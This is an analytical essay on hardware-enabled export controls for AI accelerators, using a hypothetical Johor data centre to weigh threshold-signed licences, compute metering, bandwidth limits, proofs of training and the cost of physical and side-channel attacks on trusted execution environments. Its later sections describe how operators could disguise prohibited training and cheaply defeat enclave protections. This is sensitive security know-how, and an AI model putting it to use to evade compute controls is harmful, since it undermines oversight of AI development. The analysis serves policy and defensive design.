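*Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) uses a plain list of signatures for robot software instead of a threshold signature. It notes that FROST, a well-known threshold scheme, produces one compact signature but requires the holders to exchange messages both when they create the key and when they sign. A list also shows who signed, which helps if someone later has to explain why a smuggled chip received a licence.

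The list seems better for a licence checker in firmware, which can easily check three signatures instead of one. Petrie's embedded off-switches have much less room, so a single threshold signature would suit them. Their circuits check ECDSA signatures, for which threshold signing is possible but more complicated than in the example above.

### Three of five

Suppose each holder has a 2% chance of being compromised in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that attackers control at least three of the five is

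10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² + 5 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98 + 0.02⁵ ≈ 0.00008

or about 0.008%. Suppose also that each holder is reachable 95% of the time. The same kind of calculation gives the chance that enough of them can sign on request:

| Rule | Chance that attackers can forge a licence | Chance that enough holders are reachable | Holders needed to block a licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | 2% | 95% | 1 |
| 1-of-5 | 9.6% | Over 99.99% | 5 |
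| 3-of-5 | 0.008% | 99.9% | 3 |
| 5-of-5 | 0.0000003% | 77% | 1 |

Requiring three of five key holders to sign makes both forgery and failed requests less likely than relying on a single key. Requiring all five makes forgery almost impossible, but nearly a quarter of requests would fail at the first attempt, and any one holder could shut down the data centre by refusing to sign.

The 1-of-5 rule protects the operator most. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that if a licence from any one of several major states is enough, those states must all agree before they can disable anyone's chips. However, a smuggler would then need only one friendly or careless key holder. For a sale where the main concern is smuggling, 3-of-5 looks like the better compromise.

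The calculations assume that the holders fail independently, which is doubtful. If all five keep their keys in the same model of device, one flaw could expose every key. Even a 0.1% chance of such a flaw would raise the risk of forgery from 0.008% to about 0.11%. The US government could also give orders to BIS and put heavy pressure on Nvidia, so it might need to persuade only one more holder to block the licences.

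Automation also makes the holders less independent of each other. With 333 renewals a day, they would probably let computers approve the routine ones. If all five computers relied on the same registry and location checks, one false entry could cause all of them to approve a renewal that should have been refused. The holders should therefore use different equipment and examine the evidence separately, which makes the scheme more expensive.

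Different decisions can also have different thresholds. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests a large majority for replacing the whole system and a smaller one for adjusting a setting within agreed limits. In Johor, three of the five holders might be enough to renew a licence, while all five would have to approve a new restriction.

### Storing the key and recording its use

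Each holder would normally keep its key, or its share of a key, in a hardware security module. This makes the key hard to copy, but the module cannot verify that a request is legitimate, so an intruder who controls the regulator's server can use the module to sign licences for stolen chips.

A limit on the number of signatures would reduce the damage. Anderson and Fuloria suggested that an energy regulator keep its key in equipment that normally allowed only a few thousand account takeovers a day. A limit of 500 licences a day would cover the usual 333 renewals in Johor, but it would slow recovery from an outage. After five days without signing, about 1,670 chips would be waiting, and with room for only 167 extra licences a day, clearing the backlog would take ten days. Several holders acting together should therefore be able to raise the limit in an emergency.

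The most important keys can stay offline. The master key for the internet's domain-name system, for example, sits in security modules inside safes at two American sites, and at least three of the seven officers assigned to a site must bring their credentials before anyone can use it. In 2020 a faulty safe lock delayed a scheduled use of the key by several days. A licensing authority could similarly keep a master key offline and use it a few times a year to certify an operating key, which would sign the daily licences.

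A public log would help outsiders notice misuse. Web browsers already rely on such logs for the certificates that identify websites. Each log uses chained hashes, so whoever runs it cannot delete or change an entry without being detected. If the Johor log contained 900 licences for a day when 333 were due, the other holders would know to investigate. A thief would leave forged licences out of the log, so the chip would have to reject any licence without a signed receipt from the log. Entries could use coded chip numbers to avoid revealing how busy the operator's machines were.

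Compulsory logging would also help to prove that nobody had signed something. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that a signature is itself proof of signing, but showing that a key holder did not sign would probably require evidence from every device that contains the key. For example, if 20 accelerators disappeared from Johor and the log contained no later licences for them, other governments would have good reason to think they were idle, provided the chips' hardware was still enforcing the rule.

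### Replacing a key

Signing keys need replacing after a theft, and ideally at regular intervals even without one. The Microsoft key used in the 2023 attack dated from 2016. A US government review found that Microsoft had stopped replacing keys of that kind in 2021, after the manual process contributed to a major outage. A licensing authority would also be tempted to stop replacing its keys, because a failed key change could stop 10,000 chips.

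Whether a signing key can be replaced depends on where the chip stores the matching public key. A signed update can replace a public key stored in firmware. The public keys in Petrie's off-switches are permanent, so if somebody steals the matching private key, those chips will accept forged licences for as long as they work.

Threshold signing offers a partial solution. The holders can replace everyone's shares without changing the key, 7, by choosing a new parabola that still equals 7 at zero. An attacker who had stolen two old shares would then have to start again. But three people who had kept their old shares could still sign together, so the scheme depends on departing holders destroying their shares.

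As another precaution, Anderson and Fuloria proposed that each meter contain two of its maker's public keys, one for normal use and one for emergencies. The emergency private key might stay in a bank vault, and the energy regulator would have to apply to a court to use it. They also warned against letting any energy company take over another's meters after a key theft, because an attacker who stole one company's key could then take over other companies' meters too.

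None of this stops a smuggler who has the chips and the old key, and who keeps the revocation from reaching the chips. A better defence is to limit what each operating key can do. For example, the master key could certify an operating key only for licences 1 to 12, which would last about a year at 30 days each. A thief who stole the key after the sixth licence could then give each chip only six more. Each chip would need a permanent licence counter, which Petrie's firmware design has but the main version of the off-switches lacks.

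### If the authority disappears or its members disagree

Chips may outlast the institution that licenses them, and even a temporary closure could interrupt renewals. The US government shutdown that began in October 2025 lasted 43 days, long enough for any 30-day licence to expire. BIS might have kept essential staff at work to renew licences, but an operator spending hundreds of millions of dollars on accelerators would want firmer assurance.

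Controls on nuclear weapons offer a partial model. Sastry and colleagues cite permissive action links, locks that several authorised people must release before a weapon can be used, as a precedent for shared control of AI chips. Anderson and Fuloria note that nuclear command systems also pass authority quickly to successors, so that the arsenal remains usable if the president is killed. A contract for the Johor chips could likewise name a successor to each holder of a share and specify how the successor would get a new one.

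*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a basic arrangement in which every approving state must sign a change to the rules. Each version of the rules expires after perhaps three months, and if the states cannot agree on a new one, a majority can extend the old one. No state can then impose a rule alone or stop everyone's chips by refusing to sign. A refusal would be most dangerous if the state had secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips, since it could gain a large advantage by blocking everyone else's licences.

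A group of states large enough to grant extensions could use them to cheat. After all the states approve a stricter rule, the group could secretly renew the old one for its own data centres, and the chips there could not detect that a newer rule exists. Remote attestation would expose this on chips that report, but not on chips that their owner claims to have lost. The states' signing devices could also number everything they sign and block conflicting approvals, although the report leaves the details to further research.

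A fallback that needs no licence would make all these failures less serious. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a "baseline ruleset", under which a chip without a current licence could still work in a small cluster or run models that the authorities had already approved. The Johor operator could then keep serving some customers during a dispute. But the authorities could not withdraw the fallback, even if they later found a security flaw in it or decided that an approved model was dangerous.

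### Nvidia, China and the kill-switch dispute

Nvidia opposes off-switches in principle. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that the company's GPUs did not and should not have such controls. He argued that a built-in control would be a single point of failure and "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", and compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. He did not object to monitoring and update software that works with the user's knowledge and consent.

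His argument is strongest against a secret mechanism that one party controls. A published licensing scheme with five key holders would not be secret, and it would remove one single point of failure, though a flaw in the licence checker could still affect every chip. The parking-brake objection would still apply. However many people had to agree, the scheme would be a kill switch, because a machine the Johor operator owns would stop working when somebody else withheld permission.

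Reber's main historical example, the Clipper chip, also shows a problem with shared control. The US government planned to split each chip's decryption key between two agencies so that neither could use it alone. Both agencies belonged to the same government, and this did not satisfy critics. A Malaysian buyer could reasonably raise the same objection to a scheme in which BIS, another American agency and Nvidia held the three keys.

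Nvidia was also responding to China. PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor says Nvidia* reports that, after the United States lifted its restrictions on Nvidia's H20 processor, China's Cyberspace Administration summoned the company to explain whether the chips contained back doors. Nvidia said they did not. The chips had no known licensing mechanism, so chips with an acknowledged one would presumably cause much more concern, in China and elsewhere. The key holders could use it to put pressure on a state that had bought the chips, in an unrelated dispute over trade or defence.

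The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, replies that the United States would also lose buyers without location checks, because it would have to restrict sales to whole regions and the countries there would look for Chinese suppliers. This is a reasonable defence of location checks, which leave the chip running. It is a weaker defence of licences, because a buyer may accept a chip that can be located much more readily than one that can be switched off.

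### Schemes that give the authority less power

Most proposals to reduce the risk of abuse limit what the authority can do, as well as who belongs to it.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that owners could voluntarily bind their chips to a rule that even they could not cancel for a fixed period. The Johor operator might commit its accelerators for a year in return for easier export approval, and renew the commitment before it expired. The choice would not be very free if the operator could not get chips otherwise, but no foreign agency could add conditions during the year.

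Narrower rules would also help limit abuse. The authority could apply them only to data-centre AI chips, and could replace individual licences with a regional lock, under which a chip stops working if it cannot reach a landmark server quickly enough. The landmark's owner could then decide in which regions chips could run but could not easily single out one customer, especially if the chips did not identify themselves when they contacted the landmark. The owner could still shut down a whole region by turning off its landmarks, unless the chips also accepted landmarks run by other states.

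The seller could instead fix the rules at the time of sale, or allow them only to become looser. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* calls this a ratchet, and notes that letting owners decline updates would have much the same effect. The Johor operator would know the worst case before it paid. But the regulator could not force the operator to repair a flaw in the licence checker, and the history of TrustZone suggests that there would be flaws. It therefore seems sensible to fix the purpose of the restriction, such as keeping the chips out of China, but not the code that enforces it.

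The Chip Security Act does not address who should hold an off-switch. Under a clause quoted by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Act does not require kill switches. The Fund says the Act "explicitly forbids" them, but the clause would not prevent a manufacturer from adding one or another law from requiring one. The clause does mean that officials could not use the Act itself to require kill switches, so a news report reposted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* goes too far in saying that the bill leaves the door open to remote ones. The renewable licence in the Johor sale would therefore need another legal basis, such as a condition in the export licence or a contract the operator had signed.

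## Limiting what a chip may compute

The licence in the Johor sale limits how much work each chip does, but a regulator may care more about what the work is for. Suppose the rule forbids training runs above 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the EU AI Act. Training means adjusting a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference means using the finished model, for example to answer customers' questions. Both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, so a chip's record of its own arithmetic looks much the same in either case.

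The size of a run is also hard to judge from one chip, because it depends on how thousands of chips worked together and for how long. The regulator can check a chip's location without knowing anything about the others. At about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second each, the 10,000 accelerators would reach 10²⁵ operations in 29 days. Accelerator 4,117 would contribute 10²¹ of them, about as many as it could perform in a month of serving customers. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives the example of a developer who declares 80% inference and 20% training while the whole data centre trains one model. A developer could also describe the stages of one long run as separate projects.

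Even a perfect meter would not stop developers from getting a more capable model while staying under a computation threshold. Ansari cites research on ways to do this, such as fine-tuning an existing model, copying abilities from a larger one, or using more computation when the model answers questions.

### Counting operations and traffic

The least intrusive approach uses the H100's existing counters, which also record traffic between chips. Their readings reveal little about a customer's model or data, but they can help identify the type of work. Ansari reports that classifiers using power use, network traffic, and processor and memory activity have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. However, nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against operators who disguise their work.

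An operator may not find it very hard to disguise a prohibited job if it can keep changing the job until the classifier accepts it. Disguise is riskier for an operator who needs to stay undetected, because the regulator can keep old readings and run a better classifier on them later. The changes may also slow the job down, which is a modest deterrent.

Unlike the existing counters, a signed meter would keep its count in protected circuits that software could read but not change. The chip would sign each reading the same way it signs an attestation report. If the meter was intact, the regulator could subtract January's reading from February's to learn how much work the chip had done, but not what the work was for.

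The regulator could also ask the operator to account for its total chip-hours, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls "compute accounting". The data centre keeps a register of its jobs, a verifier checks some of them, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. The Johor chips have 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the operator can account for 95%, the other 360,000 could supply about 5 × 10²³ operations, and a hidden run would need 19 months to reach 10²⁵ operations. If the operator can account for only 80%, the hidden run would need about five months. The regulator would therefore have to keep a running total over several years instead of starting afresh each month.

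Power meters outside the chips offer a separate check on the total. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes comparing their readings with the power the declared jobs should have used. This could work even if the chips' own counters were compromised, but researchers still have to develop good estimates of how much power a job needs on a given cluster.

### Limiting the links between chips

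Another approach makes large training runs inefficient without trying to recognise them. During training, chips calculate gradients, which are corrections to the model's parameters, and must share them with each other. In 2024 Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed a "fixed set", in which a chip can communicate at full speed only with a group of pre-authorised chips. According to Ansari, the US export-control agency BIS has asked for comments on a limit of 1 gigabyte per second outside such a group. For comparison, the H100's NVLink connection carries 900 gigabytes per second.

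*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests groups of 128 chips. A single group in Johor would need about six years to perform 10²⁵ operations. All 78 groups together could do it in a month, but only if they could exchange gradients quickly. For a model with 405 billion parameters, one full set of gradients is about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. With a limit of 1 gigabyte per second, sending it would take 13.5 minutes, while a training step might take only seconds. The limit would hardly affect a chatbot, because each word it sends to a customer is only a few bytes.

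The rule could be enforced with encryption. In a protocol from *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, adapted here to a fixed set:

1. The operator declares which chips will send data to which others.
2. A security processor on each chip asks the authority to approve the list and supply the other chips' public keys.
3. Each security processor generates a temporary key and sends it, in encrypted form, only to the approved chips.
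4. The chips encrypt everything they send, so a chip outside the group receives data it cannot read.

By the same paper's rough estimate, encrypting all NVLink traffic would take the equivalent of about 3% of an H100's computing power, and encrypting the slower link to the wider network would take about 0.5%.

The approach's major advantage is that it reveals almost nothing about the operator's business. Its main weakness is that developers are learning to train models with much less communication. If the groups exchanged gradients once every 500 steps, and each step took 10 seconds, a 13.5-minute transfer would lengthen the run by only 16%. Ansari notes that startups have already trained small models, with up to 10 billion parameters, across continents over ordinary internet connections.

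*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes bandwidth limits as especially promising and as needing only minor changes to existing technology, if inspectors have access to the building. Ansari rates limits built into the chip as speculative, and found no published analysis of what bandwidth would prevent frontier training but permit legitimate scientific computing. The assessments are compatible because inspectors can limit the cables between groups of chips long before anyone redesigns the chips. In Johor, such a limit would probably make a large training run slower and more expensive, but the regulator shouldn't rely on it alone.

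### The guarantee processor

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would put a second processor, the guarantee processor, in a tamper-proof enclosure with the accelerator to check what it does. In the strongest version, all data and instructions would have to pass through an interlock that the guarantee processor can read and control. The designers could then treat the accelerator as a black box and would not need to trust its internal counters.

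Reading the traffic does not immediately show what the chip is computing. No program can always determine from another program's code how that program will behave, a limit known as Rice's theorem. Petrie and Aarne would get around this by having developers declare each operation, in advance or as it happens. The guarantee processor would then recompute randomly chosen parts of the results and compare them with the accelerator's. The guarantee processor would need about 1/192 of an Nvidia Blackwell chip's computing power to check the work of one of the chip's 192 main computing units.

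Counting operations across many chips is difficult because the same operations can be counted twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each chip keeps only one running total, B reports 3,000 and A adds this to its own 2,000, giving a total of 5,000 even though the two chips performed only 3,000 operations.

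Petrie and Aarne's solution is to keep a separate count for every chip whose work could have influenced the data. When a log arrives with new data, the receiving chip updates its entry for each source s by the rule

count(s) = max(own entry for s, received entry for s)

and adds up the entries at the end. B's log says "A: 2,000, B: 1,000". When it reaches A, the entry for A stays at 2,000, so the total is 3,000. Each entry needs about 28 bytes, so a log covering all 10,000 Johor chips would take up 280 kilobytes, which is tiny compared with the data they exchange.

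A developer could try to evade the count by saving a half-trained model and later loading it as new data. To prevent this, the guarantee processor could require an auditor's signature on the hash of any large file, confirming where the file came from, or accept only files whose hashes were registered months earlier. With a cap of 10²⁵ operations per run and a three-month delay between runs, the Johor chips would need about 37 months instead of ten to accumulate 10²⁶ operations. Honest customers would face the same delay for large files that no auditor had checked.

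The rules would be signed firmware, so the authorities could change them as AI develops. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that the guarantee processor could require a licence for runs above a certain size, or require tests of a model's capabilities during training and stop the run if the scores were too high. The processor could also block the chip if the owner did not install an update about every three months. This flexibility is the proposal's main attraction, but it also makes it very important who signs the updates.

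FlexHEGs do not yet exist in this form. Their designers are confident that "some variant of this proposal is technically feasible", but expect early versions to be less secure and to enforce simpler rules than the full design. Ansari says nobody has published how much performance a chip loses when all its traffic passes through another processor.

The quickest route may be to replace the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that one version of the technology could be ready in under two years and fitted to existing chips. A network card cannot read traffic that stays inside a server or rack, but this may be acceptable for a rule about very large runs, because a rack of 72 chips as fast as an H100, working alone, would need 11 years to perform 10²⁵ operations. This limitation would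 matter more with chips several times faster.

### Signed records of code and data

Trusted execution environments could provide more detailed evidence without new hardware. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes work by the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab on credible records of how a model was trained. In EQTY Lab's approach, keys in the main processor and the GPU sign both a temporary key and a record of the software present at the start. The temporary key then signs any code or data loaded later. The same method could cover outputs, such as the finished model. An auditor who receives the files can recompute their hashes to confirm that they were the ones used.

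Checking what a chip computed reveals far more than metering it does, because the auditor may have to read the developer's code and data. The developer could keep the logs sealed unless there was an incident, or release them after a delay, when they would be less useful to competitors. Alternatively, an approved program could examine the files inside a protected environment and issue a certificate showing only whether the job complied. Somebody would have to write that program, and a developer might still disguise a prohibited job well enough to pass.

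Signed records also cannot reveal jobs that were never recorded. The operator could record an innocent job, then turn recording off and run a prohibited one. A reliable meter would show that the chip had done more work than the records account for. Petrie and Aarne suggest making licence renewal depend on this evidence. If the records accounted for only 60% of a chip's metered work, the regulator could refuse the next licence.

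### Re-running parts of the training

A training transcript lets a verifier check how a model was trained. Ansari describes a 2023 proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit in which a chip's firmware occasionally saves a snapshot of the model's parameters and records its hash. Inspectors later collect the hashes from a sample of chips. The developer has to supply a transcript containing the matching snapshots and the code and data that led from each to the next. The verifier re-runs parts of the training and checks that they produce the expected results. A snapshot from a secret run would not match any declared transcript.

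Repeating 1% of a 10²⁵-operation run would take 100 H100-class chips 29 days. That is affordable, but the verifier needs the model and data, which are among the developer's most valuable secrets. Shavit therefore proposed doing this on a neutral cluster that both sides trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this "a tall order" between rival states. It might be easier in Johor, where an independent auditor could run a small cluster inside the operator's building.

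Verification is also difficult because the same training run can give slightly different results each time. GPUs round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add them. If the verifier tolerates small differences, a developer may be able to hide cheating within them. Developers can force the chips to use a fixed order. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) reports that this slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s by 1.6–8.2%. Detecting code and data designed to fool a partial re-run is also an unsolved problem, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

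### Proving or computing without disclosure

Cryptographers have methods that could, in principle, remove the need to show anyone the model.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The developer first publishes a commitment, which works like a hash and fixes the model without disclosing it. The developer then proves that a computation used that model and followed the rules. The proof can be much cheaper to check than the computation is to repeat. For example, multiplying two tables A and B with 10,000 rows and columns takes about 10¹² multiplications by the ordinary method. To check a claimed answer C, the verifier can pick a random list of numbers r and test whether

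A × (B × r) = C × r

This test takes only 3 × 10⁸ multiplications, and a wrong answer is very unlikely to pass several such tests. Real proof systems use more complex random checks, and add random masks so the verifier learns nothing about A or B.

In secure multiparty computation, several parties calculate a result together without showing one another their inputs. Suppose three data centres want to publish their combined computing use but keep their own figures of 5, 8 and 2 secret. The first splits 5 into random parts such as 9, −7 and 3, keeps one part and gives one to each of the others. The other two do the same. Each centre then adds the parts it holds and publishes the sum. The three sums total 15, but none of them reveals any centre's figure.

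Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to work on encrypted data. The toy RSA key from earlier, (33, 3), allows this for multiplication. It encrypts 2 as 8 and 3 as 27. Multiplying 8 by 27 and taking the remainder after division by 33 gives 18, and the private key, 7, decrypts 18 to 6, which is 2 × 3. Fully homomorphic schemes also support addition, so they can run any calculation, but they are far slower than ordinary computing. They could also make enforcement harder, because neither a guarantee processor nor the chip's owner could inspect the encrypted data.

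### What the proofs cost

Zero-knowledge proofs of language models have become much faster to generate. *DiFR* (2025) cites one system that needed 2,646 seconds per token, or word fragment, for a 7-billion-parameter model, and another, zkLLM, that took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM at 388 seconds on a 7-billion-parameter model.

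In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a system that proves which model produced a response. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with requirements on the pace of AI development. FlashProve works on a model that has 400 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token, and it keeps the parameters secret. Proving takes 71–93 times as long as ordinary processing of the same text according to Song's *FlashProve-Next* (2026), and 70–95 times as long according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

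*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that took 92.5 seconds on one GPU to prove that a 32-billion-parameter model had processed 4,096 tokens. Proofs for this model took 41–50 times as long as the computation, and about 90 times as long as the same work in SGLang, a faster open-source program for running models. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's parameters.

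Both systems prove the computations of a version of the model that uses whole numbers, because exact proofs are difficult with the rounded arithmetic that GPUs normally use. In Solberg's tests, the whole-number version chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. An operator would therefore have to run the whole-number version to prove its work.

Some checks require less computation but give weaker guarantees. Song's own system checks random samples of the ordinary computation, and with its default settings a provider could skip just under half of the work without being caught. That may be enough for a customer who suspects that a provider has substituted a cheaper model, but it would be a poor way to enforce a limit on computing. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) uses multiparty computation for a check about 15 times faster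 than the best zero-knowledge method considered in the paper, but this check does not offer the same guarantees either.

Training is harder to prove than inference because the proof must also cover gradient calculations and parameter updates. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves how a finished model performs on data chosen by an auditor, but covers neither of these steps. The proof takes 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1–1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds at 13 billion. It could support a claim about the model's quality, but not about how much computation was used to train it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proves training steps, at about 17–31 seconds each, but only for small additions to an existing model.

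Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate by Baker and co-authors that proofs would multiply the cost of full training by about 500,000. The table applies this figure, and the lower figures for inference, to a 10²⁵-operation run. Without proofs, the run would take the 10,000 Johor chips 29 days and cost about $14 million at $2 per chip-hour.

| Cost of proof relative to the run | Time on the same 10,000 chips | Cost of the proof |
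|---|---|---|
| 41 times (Solberg's lowest figure for the 32-billion-parameter model) | 3.2 years | $570 million |
| 93 times (Song's highest figure for FlashProve) | 7.4 years | $1.3 billion |
| 500,000 times (estimate for full training) | 40,000 years | $7 trillion |

The first two rows optimistically assume that proving an operation takes no more computation in training than in inference. Even so, the operator would need 410,000 to 930,000 additional chips to produce the proofs as fast as the 10,000 chips trained the model. Proving every step of a large run is therefore impractical for now, but the computation needed for proofs has fallen so quickly that this could change.

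If a proof takes 41–93 times as much computation as the work it covers, proving a random sample of one step in every thousand would add only 4–9%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a scheme of this kind. The developer commits to the code, data and starting parameters, and publishes hashes of intermediate results during training. Devices on the network independently record the traffic between servers. An auditor then picks steps at random, and the developer has to prove that they match the hashes and the traffic.

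The plan's designers estimate that it would add about 2–10% to the cost of training, mainly because calculations must run in a fixed order. That estimate excludes the cost of generating the proofs. They think a proof of concept could be ready in about three years. The plan is plausible, but nobody has built it, it does not yet cover several common kinds of training, and its designers list 13 open problems.

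### Why a proof does not stop a chip

None of these cryptographic methods can prevent a chip from running a job. A chip can run a computation without proving anything about it, so an operator can prove that one run was within the limit and hide another that exceeded it. Multiparty computation can stop a particular model from running if several parties hold parts of its parameters and one withholds its part, but the chip can still run other models. Homomorphic encryption protects the data but does not limit how much the chip computes.

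The hardware has to make the chip's operation depend on the proof. Most simply, the regulator could check the proofs and renew the licence only if they accounted for enough of the metered work. Checking would be quick, since Solberg's verifier needs only 19 seconds on one processor core for the 4,096-token proof. A guarantee processor could act before the licence came up for renewal, for example by withholding a trained model until it had a valid certificate.

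### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has already sold chips that slowed down for one use. In early 2021, gamers were struggling to buy graphics cards, partly because people were using them to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that paid people for solving puzzles with their computers. That February, Nvidia announced that its GeForce RTX 3060 would mine Ethereum at about half speed. The driver checked for signs of Ethereum's mining algorithm, and Nvidia said a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and its firmware would prevent people from removing the limit. The company also launched a separate line of processors for miners.

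The limit had problems almost immediately because of the driver that Nvidia released by mistake in March. Nvidia extended the limit to more cards in May. By August a mining program could run limited cards at about 70% of their full speed, and miners later found that they could mine a second currency with the capacity the limiter held back. In February 2022 hackers who had broken into Nvidia demanded that it remove the limit. That May the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed on most of the affected cards. Ethereum stopped using mining in September, and Nvidia dropped the limit soon afterwards.

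The limiter therefore lasted about 15 months before miners defeated it completely, and they could partly bypass it for much of that time. They defeated it with software, without opening the chips. This is discouraging for any rule that depends on recognising a type of work, especially since Ethereum mining was easy to recognise. It used one published algorithm with a distinctive pattern of memory access, whereas AI training takes many forms and shares most of its operations with permitted work.

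But the limiter is only a partial guide to how well a licence would work. It had no signed permissions to renew, no regulator checked the cards, and Nvidia wanted to discourage miners, not enforce a law. A chip that stops all work without a licence does not need to identify the work, so the miners' methods would not directly apply to it. They are more relevant to classifiers and meters. The Johor operator could mix a prohibited training run with its customers' jobs until the readings looked normal, much as miners combined two currencies.

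## Keeping the owner from defeating the mechanism

The Johor operator doesn't need to forge a signature if it can open a server and change how the hardware behaves. Every licence, report and location check is reliable only if the operator has not tampered with the hardware.

Most commercial trusted execution environments are sold without a promise that they can withstand attacks by their owner. *AMD SEV-SNP* explains that AMD's design protects against a cloud company that runs malicious host software, but assumes the company won't attack the running hardware. A regulator cannot make that assumption about the Johor operator.

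Nvidia's promise is slightly broader. Nertney and Mandakolathur list "basic physical attacks", such as using a device to eavesdrop on the connections around the GPU, among the threats that its confidential computing should resist. They exclude sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service, such as cutting the power. Researchers often make similar assumptions. *PAL*M* (2026), a proposal for attesting the properties of AI models, assumes that the H100's hardware is trustworthy and excludes attackers who tap memory connections or swap one GPU for another.

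### Three kinds of attack

Side-channel leakage is information that escapes through a device's physical behaviour. A processor may draw slightly more power, take slightly longer or emit more light depending on the secret it is using, and an attacker who measures this can sometimes infer the secret. Attacks vary widely in the access they need. AMD's *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port* describes an attack that exposes the confidential configuration of some programmable chips. The attack requires unrestricted access to the back of the silicon and specialised laboratory equipment, and AMD considers it outside the chips' threat model. *SKYFALL* describes an attack that needs only privileged software to recover data from protected virtual machines on AMD processors, and AMD has assigned the flaw a vulnerability number.

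An attacker can induce a fault by disturbing a chip, for example with a voltage change or a laser, so that it makes an error the attacker can exploit. Ledger Donjon's *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* (2026) reports an attack on a small Raspberry Pi processor that recovered a secret from one-time-programmable memory, the kind of memory in which an accelerator might store its identity. The attack needed physical access, destructive preparation and about $250,000 of equipment. Software can also cause faults. Schneier's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) describes a demonstration by researchers in which memory faults on a consumer graphics card gave an attacker full control of the host computer. The researchers said a workstation card was also vulnerable, but they did not demonstrate the attack on a data-centre accelerator.

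A chip's owner can record or interfere with memory traffic by placing an interposer, a small circuit board, on the wires between the processor and its memory. Encryption is meant to prevent this, but server processors encrypt so much memory that their designers left out some protections to save time and money. Identical data at the same address produces identical encrypted data, and the processor cannot verify that the data it reads back is current. Researchers have exploited both weaknesses since 2025.

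### Cheap attacks on server memory

Attacks on memory connections once seemed to require a well-funded laboratory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for the equipment. The recent attacks cost far less:

- Battering RAM (2025) needed brief access to a server's motherboard and a module costing less than €50. According to KU Leuven, whose researchers developed it with the University of Birmingham, it extracted sensitive data from Intel and AMD servers and could do so without leaving a trace.
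- WireTap (2025) came from Georgia Tech and Purdue. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of the interposers in these two projects at $50 to $1,000. Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, reports that WireTap let users of two blockchain services run work outside the protected environment while attesting that it was inside.
- TEE.fail (2025) extended the attack to the newer DDR5 memory for under $1,000, given physical access and control of the server's software. It extracted an Intel attestation key from a fully updated machine, and it also took signing keys from a protected virtual machine on a recent AMD processor.
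- DDRop (2026) needs control of the server's software and one brief visit. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, list $159 of parts. They could read a protected machine's memory under Intel TDX's default settings and make a rogue virtual machine attest as a trusted one.

The manufacturers have not treated these attacks as product failures. Intel said in *TEE.fail* (2025) that WireTap and Battering RAM were specific to an older generation of servers and that such physical attacks remained out of scope. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations because such attacks were out of scope. De Meulemeester and colleagues also disclosed DDRop to both companies before publishing it. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026),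 the researchers describe it as the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, rather than only read its data.

At eight accelerators per server, the Johor data centre has 1,250 servers. Fitting every server with a DDRop device would cost about $199,000 in parts, or $20 per accelerator. This excludes labour and development costs, but the researchers have already published the designs. A smuggling firm could easily afford the equipment.

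Some attacks do not require physical access. *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's SEV-SNP that lets whoever controls the host read protected memory or forge attestation reports.

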